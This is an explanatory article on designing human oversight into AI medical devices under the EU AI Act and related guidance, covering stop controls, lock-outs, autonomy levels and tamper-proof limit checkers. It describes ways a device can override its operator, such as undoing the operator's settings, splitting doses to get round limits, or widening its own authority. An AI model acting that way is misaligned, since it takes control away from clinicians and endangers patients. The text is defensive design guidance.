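# Human oversight design for AI medical devices: keeping the operator in control

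## What the oversight requirement says and which devices it covers

Human oversight of an AI medical device means the arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, correct and stop the device while it is in use. EU law will require such arrangements for most medical devices that contain AI, and EU guidance for manufacturers also calls for built-in limits that the device cannot override. These devices range from software that reads scans to machines that treat patients without waiting for anyone's approval.

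An insulin pump that sets its own dose is one of those machines. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software predicts future levels, and the pump raises, lowers or pauses insulin delivery. The wearer can suspend delivery or change the target level, and the manufacturer limits how much insulin the pump can give. Too much insulin can cause seizures, coma and death, and nobody can remove a dose once the pump has delivered it.

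Such a pump most obviously overrides its wearer when it keeps delivering insulin after the wearer has pressed "suspend". But the wearer has also lost control if the software restores a setting they had changed, raises its own dose limit, or delivers a large dose before they could read the warning. All of this can happen without the machine having intentions, through an ordinary software fault or an algorithm tuned only to hold glucose near the target.

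### The sentence and its source

Recital 73 is part of the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The recitals explain the articles that follow. Under Recital 73, oversight measures should guarantee, "where appropriate", that an AI system has "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it stays "responsive to the human operator". The people overseeing the system should have the competence, training and authority for the job, and the system should give them the information they need to decide whether, when and how to step in.

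Medical device regulators took up the phrase in June 2025, in a set of questions and answers about how the AI Act fits together with the EU's two device regulations, one for medical devices in general and one for laboratory tests. The Medical Device Coordination Group, on which every member state has a seat, endorsed the document (MDCG, 2025), as did the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced it on 19 June.

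The answer to question 18 closely follows the recital, but it names the manufacturer as the party that must design the constraints in. The sentence also omits the clause on competence and training and the words "where appropriate". Without those two words, a conditional recommendation reads like a general one. A manufacturer who knew only the guidance could conclude that every high-risk device needs such a constraint, whereas the recital allows exceptions for devices with little to constrain, such as software that only marks a suspicious area on a scan.

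### What Article 14 requires

The binding rule is in Article 14 of the Act, and reading it takes three terms. The manufacturer is the company that designs the device and places it on the market; the Act calls it the "provider". The deployer is the hospital, practice or other body under whose authority people use the device. The operator is the person supervising the device in use: a nurse, a surgeon, the wearer of the pump. (Elsewhere the Act uses "operator" for companies and institutions, importers and distributors among them, but the "human operator" of recital 73 can only sensibly be a person.)

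Paragraph 1 of the consolidated text, online as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system with suitable interface tools so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Because oversight must be effective, a stop button that nobody could reach in time would probably not meet this requirement, even if it satisfied a checklist.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers risks from both proper use and foreseeable misuse, especially those that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore a backstop, and it does not excuse a badly designed dosing algorithm.

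Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to match the device's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The manufacturer may build measures into the device where technically feasible, identify measures in advance for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The ceiling on the pump's dose is a built-in measure, while an instruction that ward staff check the patient's glucose by hand every few hours is a measure for the deployer.

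Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do. The manufacturer has to supply the device in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the device can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it;
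- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the device in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Manufacturers can deliver some of these abilities much more fully than others. An engineer can build and test a stop button, but awareness of automation bias is a state of the operator's mind, which a manufacturer can encourage but not guarantee. The "safe state" in (e) also takes more thought than it first appears to, since switching off a ventilator, for example, would not make the patient safe.

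Paragraph 4 fits awkwardly with devices that patients use at home. The duty concerns how the manufacturer supplies the device "to the deployer", and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity. For this reason, MDCG warns against equating the deployer with the "user" in the device regulations, who may be a health professional or a lay person. Someone who wears a pump at home is a user, and an operator in the sense used here, but not a deployer. If a clinic provides the pump and stays responsible for its use, the clinic may be the deployer, but if the patient buys it privately, there may be no deployer. Paragraph 1 refers only to "natural persons" and so protects the wearer in both cases, but the list of five abilities in paragraph 4 seems designed for cases where an institution stands between the manufacturer and the patient.

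### What is binding and what is not

The sentence that manufacturers most often meet, about constraints that the system cannot override, appears in the recital and the guidance but not in Article 14, the only one of the three that is legally binding. A recital helps courts to interpret the articles but creates no duty of its own. The guidance has even less legal weight. Its opening page states that its views are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret EU law with binding effect.

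Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, tells manufacturers that Article 14 of the Act requires technical solutions that let people intervene in critical decisions and that the system cannot override. This is wrong as a reading of the Article's words, but it may well be right about how assessors will apply them, because much of the recital follows from the Article anyway. If the operator must be able to stop the device and reverse what it does, the device has to be "responsive to the human operator", whatever the recital's legal status. The Article gives the least support to the demand that the AI be unable to alter its own limits. One can still argue for that demand from paragraph 1, on the ground that nobody can effectively oversee a device that can rewrite the limits they are relying on. A manufacturer would be unwise to develop a product on the assumption that the Article allows this.

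### Four ways a device can override its operator

Neither the recital nor the guidance explains what "overridden by the system itself" means in practice. Separating self-override into four forms is useful because each has different causes and needs a different remedy. The figures in the examples are illustrative.

A device can fail to respond to a stop command. For example, the wearer of an insulin pump presses "suspend" but insulin keeps flowing, perhaps because the command passes through the same software that calculates doses and that software has frozen. Of the ways an operator can lose control, Article 14 covers this one most directly, in point (e).

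An insulin pump can also accept a command and later undo it. Suppose that before going for a run, the wearer raises the glucose target from 110 to 150 milligrams per decilitre so that the pump will give less insulin. Twenty minutes later, an optimisation routine recalculates the target and resets it to 110. Each step may have worked as its programmer intended. But point (d) gives the operator the power to override and reverse the output, and the operator hardly has that power if the pump can cancel a correction after twenty minutes without the operator knowing.

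Built-in limits can also fail. In the simplest case, the AI component has write access to the file that stores the limit, and a software update or learning routine changes the number. Software can also evade a limit without changing it. If an insulin pump may give no more than 5 units in a single dose, software that gives 5 units four times in twenty minutes stays within the limit but delivers 20 units, because the limit covers each dose and not the total. An algorithm that searches for the quickest way to lower glucose will tend to find such gaps, even if nobody planned it. Evasion is the form of failure that the wording of recital 73 fits best and that Article 14 addresses least.

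Finally, a device can act before the operator is able to respond. Suppose the pump announces a large correction dose and allows ten seconds to cancel it. A sleeping wearer who needs thirty seconds to wake, find the controller and read the message cannot cancel in time, even though the cancel button works. Article 14 does not specify how much time an operator must have, so the manufacturer has to work out a figure from the clinical situation and defend it.

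### The devices

How much each form matters depends on what the device does. Advising devices give information or a recommendation and leave the action to a clinician. Examples include software that flags a possible stroke on a scan or estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Such a device has few ways to act against the clinician's instructions. The more likely failure is that the clinician stops checking its output, which is why point (b) of Article 14 singles out systems that provide recommendations.

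Closed-loop devices measure a bodily variable and automatically adjust treatment in response. Examples include the insulin pump and a ventilator that adjusts the oxygen it delivers. All four forms of self-override can occur in these devices, and often no one is watching when the device acts.

Robotic devices move instruments in or around the patient's body. Many surgical robots only carry out the surgeon's hand movements, but as a robot takes over parts of a task, a person has less time to step in usefully. Stopping the robot can itself do harm, and MDCG exempts critical parts of highly autonomous surgery from human intervention.

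Conversational devices exchange text or speech with patients, for example to ask about symptoms or support them through a course of therapy. Their limits restrict what they may say, such as a bar on recommending a change of dose. The operator may be a clinician who reads the transcripts the next day, or the patient may be the only person present, which makes it harder to say who is overseeing what. Some products combine several kinds of device, such as a pump with a conversational app that answers the wearer's questions.

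### Which of them count as high-risk

Article 14 applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. AI in medical devices is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a medical device itself or a safety component of one, and the device must need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that EU states designate to examine devices before manufacturers may sell them. EU law sorts medical devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III by rising risk, and laboratory tests into Classes A to D. MDCG applies the conditions to these classes as follows.

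| Device | Notified body involved? | High-risk AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, ordinary | No | No |
| Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| Classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| Products without a medical purpose that the device regulation covers (its Annex XVI) | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory tests, Class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| Laboratory tests, Class A, sterile, and Classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
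| Devices that a health institution makes for its own use | No | No |

A device's class determines its AI Act category, and containing high-risk AI does not move a device into a higher class. In practice, most devices with AI count as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support among the products that generally need a notified body, and expects only a narrow group of self-certified devices to fall outside the high-risk category. The device regulation's classification rules put closed-loop systems in Class III. However, a hospital that develops a sepsis predictor for its own wards falls outside this route to high-risk status (last row of the table), even if the predictor does the same job as a commercial product that is covered.

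An amendment to the Act in 2026 narrowed the "safety component" condition. AI that serves only user assistance, convenience, performance optimisation or similar non-safety purposes no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A feature that reminds the wearer to reorder supplies would probably no longer qualify, but the dosing algorithm still would. Borderline cases will depend on European Commission guidelines, a draft of which opened for a five-week consultation on 19 May 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

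### When the requirement takes effect

Manufacturers do not yet have to comply with Article 14. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

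The negotiations nearly removed medical devices from the Act's direct scope. Trade associations such as MedTech Europe wanted a single route to market through the device regulations. The European Parliament proposed moving product laws, including those on medical devices, to a part of the Act under which the AI requirements apply to a product only through its sector's own legislation. The final text moved only machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Medical device manufacturers will therefore have to satisfy both the Act and the device regulations.

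Two provisions of the Omnibus could still soften that result. One requires the Commission to adopt supplementary rules by 2 August 2027 specifying where AI Act requirements may be limited because sector law already gives equal or better protection. Article 14 is among the requirements that may be limited, though it seems a weaker candidate than most. The device regulations have detailed rules on risk management, for example, but on human oversight MDCG could cite only their general requirement that devices be safe and perform as intended.

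Under the other provision, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A pump launched in July 2028 could remain on sale for years with no duty under Article 14, while a competing pump launched that September would have to comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include devices sold to public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

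A separate reform could change the rules again before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the two device regulations. According to Taylor Wessing, the revision would make them the primary framework for AI in medical devices and leave the AI Act only a limited role. The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament is due to vote in December 2026. The member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position on 8 December.

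The same day, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the governments' position would create safety gaps by reducing independent inspections and lowering safety requirements for AI. Its members make their money from inspections, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its point about inspections still matters for oversight, because high-risk status depends on a notified body being involved. If the reform removed that involvement for some class of device, Article 14 would no longer apply to the AI in it, even if the text of Article 14 stayed the same.

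The United States has no single rule that corresponds to Article 14. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices individually, attaches conditions to particular types of device, and publishes guidance on subjects such as user interface testing and planned changes to AI software. The sentence in recital 73 has no American counterpart, but a manufacturer of insulin pumps should still expect FDA reviewers to ask about dose limits, alarms and the return to manual control.

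## Deciding what the device may do alone and who has the last word

Before designing a limit or a stop button, a manufacturer has to decide what the device will do without human approval. It starts by listing the device's functions and deciding how much of each the machine will do and how much a person will do. Few devices can use the same division for every function. An insulin pump, for example, may display glucose readings, suggest a mealtime dose, raise the background insulin and stop delivery when glucose drops, and the wearer needs a different kind of control over each.

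### Listing the functions

Five categories cover nearly every function:

- It informs. The device shows a measurement or an estimate and leaves open what to do about it.
- It recommends. The device proposes a particular action, and a person carries it out or doesn't.
- It acts after approval. The device can carry out the action itself, but only once the operator has agreed.
- It acts under supervision. The device goes ahead while the operator watches and can step in.
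- It acts alone. Nobody is watching at the time, though someone may read the records later.

The boundary between approval and supervision is the easiest to blur. The two differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If a nurse has to leave for another bed, a dose that needs approval waits, while the device gives a supervised dose anyway. The manufacturer should list a message such as "dose in ten seconds unless cancelled" as supervision, even though it looks like a request for approval.

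Some functions need a finer breakdown. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a scheme from a 2017 International Electrotechnical Commission technical report that separates four activities: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. For example, the software of a robot that cuts bone for a knee replacement might generate a cutting plan, which the surgeon selects by accepting or changing it. The robot then executes the cut while the surgeon and the robot's sensors monitor it. If the manufacturer writes only "semi-automatic" in its design file, readers can't tell which of the four activities a person still performs.

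### The FDA's two-axis scheme

How much independence a function should have depends partly on what happens when it is wrong. The FDA combined independence and the consequences of error in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper on devices built around models that generate text, images or audio. The agency says the paper is a request for views, not draft or final guidance. The comment period ended on 19 October.

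In the scheme, risk rises with the independence of the function and with the consequence of relying on an incorrect output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The consequence ranges from limited to severe.

The FDA's examples show how the axes interact. A score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event is non-directive information, whereas telling a patient to seek emergency care directs an action. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports several more examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even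 though the device only supplies information in both cases. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. MedTech Dive also reports this last pair. A manufacturer therefore can't make a function low-risk just by leaving the last step to a person.

Cautious wording doesn't help much either. According to Innolitics, the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum and judges it on substance, so an instruction is still an instruction if "talk to your doctor" is added. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes other factors that the agency is weighing. Patients may be less able than professionals to tell whether an output is reliable, and generalists may be less able than specialists. A tool that decides when to escalate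 care can do harm by escalating too much as well as too little. A conversation can also grow more directive as it goes on, so a chatbot that the manufacturer has listed under "informs" may be making recommendations by the tenth message. The list of functions then has to record what the function must not turn into, and the design has to enforce that limit.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not tied regions of the grid to amounts of evidence or to its existing Classes I, II and III. The scheme's third step seems to cover both approval before the device acts and supervision while it acts, which a designer should keep separate.

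Lenz compares the two axes with ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which rates the probability and severity of harm. On this view, a more independent function gets less oversight, so an incorrect output is more likely to cause harm. That holds if all else is equal, but independence doesn't make the output less accurate. A very reliable function acting alone could injure fewer patients than a mediocre one whose suggestions a tired clinician approves. The grid seems more useful for deciding how much proof a function needs than for deciding whether it should be autonomous.

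### What surgical robots do now

Surgery has its own scale of autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 FDA database records and found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023, either for the first time or with added capabilities. They sorted the robots into five levels. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* defines the top two more fully.

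| Level | What the robot does | Number of robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under the surgeon's oversight | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs complete procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
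| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. At Levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the automated actions and decides which ones the robot should execute. Under the five categories, these robots act after approval and then under supervision. Lee and colleagues think this reliance on the surgeon may be adequate for current robots but not for more autonomous ones. They also caution that levels of autonomy don't fully capture risk, because risk depends on the procedure. Harvesting hair follicles and milling a hip socket are both Level 3, but a mistake in milling is far more serious. The FDA's consequence axis accounts for this difference in severity.

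The levels in the table are also less settled than they look. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone-milling robots at level 4 of a six-level scale, along with lasers that reshape the cornea and machines that deliver a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. In each case, the clinician approves a plan and the machine carries it out as a programmed sequence. Lee and colleagues, however, put a bone-milling robot at level 3. The disagreement arises because a single number has to cover both how long a machine runs without a hand on the controls and how much it decides. An eye laser, for example, runs by itself but decides very little. The Electrotechnical Commission's four activities avoid this problem by separating execution from the choice of plan.

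Experimental robots leave more of the decisions to software. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University tested a system called SRT-H on a lengthy phase of gallbladder removal, a sequence of 17 tasks in which the robot had to identify and grip ducts and arteries, place clips and cut. The team trained it on captioned videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*. It succeeded on all eight test gallbladders, none of which had appeared in its training, but took longer than a surgeon would. It also responded to the team's spoken commands during the operation, as Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* reports, so a person could still correct it.

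Eight successes are encouraging but only weak evidence of safety. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still succeed on eight in a row about one time in twenty. These organs were also outside a living body, so they didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, moved on to live animals. They recorded surgeons removing the appendix from four rabbits with hand-held instruments, trained a control program on 849 of those recordings, and ran it on two robot arms in four other rabbits. It completed three of the four operations. The surgeon told the robot which phase of the operation it was in, because the software meant to recognise the phase from video had failed with the endoscope the team used in the live operations. Yee, Oh and colleagues therefore do not claim full autonomy.

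The control of the cutting current is a good model for deciding function by function what a device may do alone. The program moved the instruments by itself, but it could switch on the current, the most dangerous function, only when five conditions were met: the signal exceeded a threshold, the program had made two requests in a row, the jaw of the cutting instrument was closed, the system was armed, and an operator interlock permitted it.

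### Where the overseer comes among the risk controls

In its answer to Question 19 of the EU guidance, MDCG says that human oversight can count as an ordinary risk management measure, such as a stop button. But the device regulations already impose an order of priority, and assigning someone to watch for each remaining hazard isn't the first step. The manufacturer first eliminates or reduces risks through safe design and manufacture. For risks that it can't eliminate, it adds protective measures, including alarms where necessary. Information for safety, such as warnings and instructions, comes last.

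A software failure might cause an infusion pump to deliver a whole syringe of a drug at once. Fitting a motor too slow to empty the syringe quickly is safe design. Adding an alarm that sounds when the flow exceeds the programmed rate, and a button to stop the flow, is a protective measure. Telling nurses in the manual to check the flow every fifteen minutes is information. The second and third measures involve human oversight. A manufacturer that relies on the nurse without first considering safe design has skipped a step, and would have to explain why it could not have fitted the slower motor.

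There is sometimes a good reason to rely on a person instead of a design safeguard. A nurse who knows the patient may see immediately whether their confusion is a side effect or an old problem, which a motor cannot detect. People are good at noticing that a situation has departed from what the designer expected. They are a poor substitute for design when harm arrives faster than anyone can react, when errors are so rare that the overseer has stopped expecting them, or when the overseer has no information apart from the device's own output. A patient reading a chatbot's advice on insulin usually has nothing else to check it against, so asking the patient to "verify" the advice would reduce the manufacturer's apparent responsibility more than the risk.

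### Locking the operator out

MDCG then describes a professional overseeing a surgical robot with "variable possibilities to 'override'" it, which suggests that the power to override may differ from one part of an operation to another. Although its guidance elsewhere calls for devices to respond to their operators, MDCG goes on to say that the software "should not allow human intervention in critical parts" of surgery by a highly autonomous device, "whereby leaving the patient at risk".

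The wording can be read in two ways. The broad reading is that the operator may not intervene in any critical part, because intervening there is dangerous. The narrow reading is that the software should block only interventions that would leave the patient at risk and allow others, even at a critical moment. MDCG doesn't define "critical parts" or "highly autonomous" and gives no example. It leaves the matter to the manufacturer's risk assessment.

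There are good arguments for a lock-out. If someone leans on the stop pedal while a robot is closing a clip across a bleeding artery, and the jaws release halfway, the bleeding resumes. The surgeon may then need half a minute to reach the vessel by hand, when the robot would have finished in two seconds. People also press stop because something startled them, or grab the controls while the robot is moving and steer against it. Each point at which a person can interrupt is also another situation the manufacturer must design for and test.

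The main argument against a lock-out is that it does the most damage when the robot is wrong. If the software has mistaken the bile duct for an artery, the surgeon watching the screen may be the only safeguard left, and the lock-out removes it. The manufacturer would also have to foresee every way a critical step could go wrong, but an overseer is there largely to deal with what nobody foresaw.

The software must also correctly detect when a critical part begins and ends. In the rabbit experiments, the phase-recognition software failed after a change of endoscope. A lock-out that depended on such software could shut the surgeon out at the wrong moment or fail to let the surgeon back in.

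Article 14 gives the operator the power to halt the device in a safe state, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". A device halfway through closing a clip is arguably not yet in a safe state, so a short delay looks defensible. A complete lock-out is harder to reconcile with the Article, which outranks MDCG's guidance. Under a lock-out, hospitals and courts might still hold the surgeon responsible for a step the surgeon had no power to stop.

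Hospital infusion pumps are a useful comparison because they already restrict their operators. Many have a drug library, which lists the dose limits the hospital has set for each drug. If a nurse programs a rate above a soft limit, the pump shows a warning, and the nurse can confirm the rate and continue. Above a hard limit, the pump won't run until the nurse enters a lower rate. Suppose a drug has a soft limit of 10 millilitres an hour and a hard limit of 50. A nurse can confirm a rate of 12 for an unusually large patient, but the pump won't run if the nurse types 75 instead of 7.5.

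Hard limits on infusion pumps show that locking an operator out can be sensible. Such a limit blocks only an increase, so the nurse can still stop the pump or turn it down at any time. The hospital chose the limit beforehand, without time pressure, and can revise it if it proves wrong. When the limit blocks an increase, the nurse usually has time to telephone a pharmacist. A surgical lock-out, by contrast, would prevent the operator from stopping a moving machine whenever the software judged the moment critical.

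The infusion pump is therefore a precedent for blocking a dangerous action, but a weak one for excluding the operator altogether. Even blocking needs some care, because suddenly stopping a drug that is holding up a patient's blood pressure can be as dangerous as an overdose. Pumps still let the nurse stop such a drug, and rely on alarms and training to prevent mistakes.

A lock-out might be justified when it would prevent more injuries than it allows. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a critical step lasts three seconds and that in 10,000 operations someone needlessly stops the robot during that step 20 times. Five of those stops cause serious bleeding. The robot itself makes a dangerous error during the step 10 times, and in three seconds the surgeon prevents only 1 of the resulting injuries. Locking the surgeon out would prevent the 5 injuries from needless stops but allow the 1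 that the surgeon would have prevented.

If the step lasts a minute, the surgeon has more time to see what is happening and prevents 8 of the 10 injuries. If needless stops do the same harm as before, the lock-out avoids those 5 injuries but allows the 8 that the surgeon would have prevented. The length of the locked period therefore matters a great deal, and a manufacturer that labels a whole ten-minute dissection "critical" has probably made it far too long.

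The calculation also depends on the robot's error rate, which is 1 in 1,000 in this example. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 consecutive operations without such an error, whereas the gallbladder team had eight. Nobody could yet responsibly estimate these numbers for an autonomous robot working on soft tissue.

Most of the benefit of a full lock-out is possible without one. The robot can accept the stop command immediately, show that it has done so, finish closing the clip and then halt. The manufacturer can block steering during those seconds but keep the stop command active. It can also have the robot request approval just before a step that is dangerous to interrupt, while the surgeon can still refuse without causing harm. A surgeon who sees that the clip is on the wrong vessel could force an immediate halt with a second,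 deliberate action. All of this fits the narrow reading of MDCG's sentence, which is the better one to design for. A manufacturer that wants a complete lock-out should have to show that finishing the step is safer than any available interruption, including when the robot has made the mistake.

### A worked example: closed-loop sedation

The same choices arise in a device with no moving instruments, such as a hypothetical one that sedates patients during an endoscopy. It gives propofol, a fast-acting drug that can suppress breathing and has no antidote. A forehead sensor estimates the depth of sedation, other sensors track breathing and blood oxygen, and software adjusts the flow of the drug. The operator, an anaesthetist in the room, sets a working range for the flow rate. The manufacturer sets a higher ceiling that automatic control may never exceed. The allocation below is illustrative.

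| Function | Category | Who starts it | Who can stop it | Who prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the estimated depth of sedation | Informs | Device, continuously | Nobody while the drug is running | Operator, who may disregard the estimate |
| Suggest a target depth | Recommends | Device | Operator | Operator |
| Begin sedation | Acts after approval | Operator | Operator | Whichever side is against starting; the device will not start without working sensors |
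| Adjust the rate within the working range | Acts under supervision | Device | Operator | Operator |
| Raise the rate above the working range but below the ceiling | Acts after approval | Operator, at the device's request | Operator | Operator |
| Raise the rate above the ceiling | Never in automatic mode | Nobody | Does not arise | The built-in limit |
| Pause the drug when breathing weakens | Acts under supervision | Device | Operator, only by taking manual control | Device in automatic mode; operator in manual mode |
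| Resume automatic delivery after a pause | Acts after approval | Operator | Operator | Whichever side is for waiting |
| End automatic control | Acts alone on a fault; otherwise at the operator's command | Operator or device | Nobody can cancel it | Whichever side is for ending it |

In most rows, the lower dose applies when the operator and the device disagree. Either can reduce the dose, but automatic delivery can rise above the working range only if the operator agrees, and it can never rise above the ceiling. A separate component, the limit checker, enforces the ceiling so that the dosing software can't change it. The operator can stop the drug in every row.

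The pause for weak breathing was the hardest row of the table to fill in. Suppose the breathing sensor slips off. The device detects no breaths and pauses the drug, and the patient begins to wake with an endoscope still in place. If the anaesthetist had no way to override the pause, a loose sensor could wake the patient. But if a single button press could cancel it, a hurried operator would sooner or later cancel a pause the patient needed. In the table, the anaesthetist can therefore switch to manual control and give the drug directly, but can't make the automatic mode continue despite its own alarm. Switching takes a deliberate act and makes it clear to everyone in the room that the software is no longer safeguarding the patient's breathing.

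Another manufacturer might fill in some rows differently, and a device for intensive care, where patients stay sedated for days, probably should have a different table. But every cell needs an answer before anyone writes the software. If a cell is left empty, a programmer will end up deciding the conflict, perhaps without noticing it.

### Widening a device's authority over time

The division of decisions between device and operator can change over the product's life. Junior doctors take on riskier work as they prove themselves, and a device might likewise be allowed to do more as it proves reliable. In Britain this idea has come to be called "earned autonomy", a phrase that originally meant something else.

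On 23 February 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that advised the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, discussed "earned autonomy", under which manufacturers with a strong record of responsible practice could have a more streamlined review before selling a product (*Summary minutes*, 2026). The scheme would have given more autonomy to companies without giving devices any freedom to act. Members thought it would depend on how well the company monitored its products in use. The chair stressed that the model was theoretical and "not under active development".

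In June, HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026) reported on the minutes of another meeting, this one about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. Commissioners advised that agents should "demonstrate capability over time before being exposed to higher risk activities", much as health professionals do. They welcomed a framework with tiers based on an agent's level of autonomy, but wanted further work on what else should determine the level of regulation. Lee and colleagues similarly said of surgical robots that autonomy alone does not measure risk. The Commission's final recommendations in September included staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The government has not yet decided whether to adopt the recommendations.

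This kind of progression works best one function at a time. The sedation device might at first need approval for every rate change, then move to supervised adjustment once its record justified it, while the rule on resuming after a pause stayed the same. The comparison with a junior doctor has limits. A doctor who changes hospital keeps most of their skill, whereas the system in the rabbit experiments lost a whole function because the endoscope was different. A software update can also change a device so much that its good record no longer applies. Under supervision, operators catch some errors before they cause injury, so a low injury rate may reflect the skill of the anaesthetists. The manufacturer would need to count how often they stepped in and work out what would probably have happened if they hadn't.

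People also have to authorise each step that widens the device's authority, and they must be able to take that authority back. A device that moved itself from approval to supervision after, say, a thousand doses without a correction would be loosening its own limits, even if every dose had been right.

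## Building limits that the AI cannot change

To keep the AI from changing a limit, the manufacturer enforces it in a separate component that the AI has no way to reach. The AI proposes what to do, and this component, a much simpler limit checker, blocks or reduces any proposal that would break a limit. Only the checker can send commands to the actuator, the part that acts on the patient, such as the motor of an infusion pump.

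### How a command reaches the patient

Suppose the AI in an insulin pump calculates that the patient needs 3 units an hour. The command then goes through five steps.

1. The AI sends its proposal in a fixed format with room for a number and nothing else. A language model may have produced a page of reasoning in favour of 3 units, but the checker never receives it.
2. The checker looks up the limits in its own memory, recent deliveries in its own log, and the time on its own clock.
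3. It compares the proposal with each limit and passes, reduces or rejects it.
4. It sends the resulting command to the motor and measures how far the motor turns.
5. It adds the measured amount to the log.

Measuring the delivered amount matters because motors stick and overrun. FDA's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists a difference between the delivered amount and the amount the algorithm set as a hazard. A checker that logged only its own commands would miss this difference. The log also allows a limit on the running total, and the guidance mentions both a maximum rate and a maximum cumulative amount.

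Manufacturers can separate the checker from the AI to different degrees. The checker may have its own processor, memory and power supply. A cheaper option is to run both programs on one chip, with memory protection that stops the AI program from writing to the checker's memory. The AI then can't change the limits, but a power dip or an operating system crash can stop both programs at once. The weakest arrangement is a few lines of code inside the AI program that keep its output within the limits. A fault in that program can overwrite the limits or skip those lines, so they protect the patient only while the program works properly.

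Permissions have to prevent the AI from sending commands to the actuator without going through the checker. If the pump takes commands from any computer on the hospital network, for example, the AI could send one directly. The manufacturer can prevent this by connecting the checker to the pump with a dedicated wire, or by having the pump accept only commands with a digital signature that the checker alone can produce.

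A hardware interlock is a physical arrangement that makes a dangerous action impossible or cuts the power when one begins. For example, a motor too slow to empty a syringe quickly limits the rate of delivery whatever the software does. But that limit is the same for a child as for a large adult, so the manufacturer has to set it high enough for the patient who needs the most and leave finer limits to the checker.

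Those finer limits differ between patients, so somebody must be able to change them. As in the sedation example, the manufacturer can fix an outer limit in the checker and let the clinician choose a value within it, using a login that the AI doesn't have. The checker stores the value with a signature and does not run if the signature no longer matches the value.

The checker can also fail. If it crashes, the pump shouldn't keep following the last command. Designers commonly let the motor run only while the checker keeps sending a permission signal, perhaps once a second. When the signal stops, the device ends automatic control and enters a fallback mode that is safe for the patient.

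A silent failure of the checker is more dangerous than an obvious one. If a memory error turns a limit of 40 into 400, the checker will pass almost anything while appearing to work. Storing each limit twice, in different forms, and comparing the copies before each use catches most such errors. Under the guidance, manufacturers should consider any single fault and the possible interactions between faults. A broken checker causes no harm until the AI proposes something excessive, so the first fault can go unnoticed for months before the second occurs. The device therefore needs to test its checker regularly.

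### The Simplex architecture and insulin safety layers

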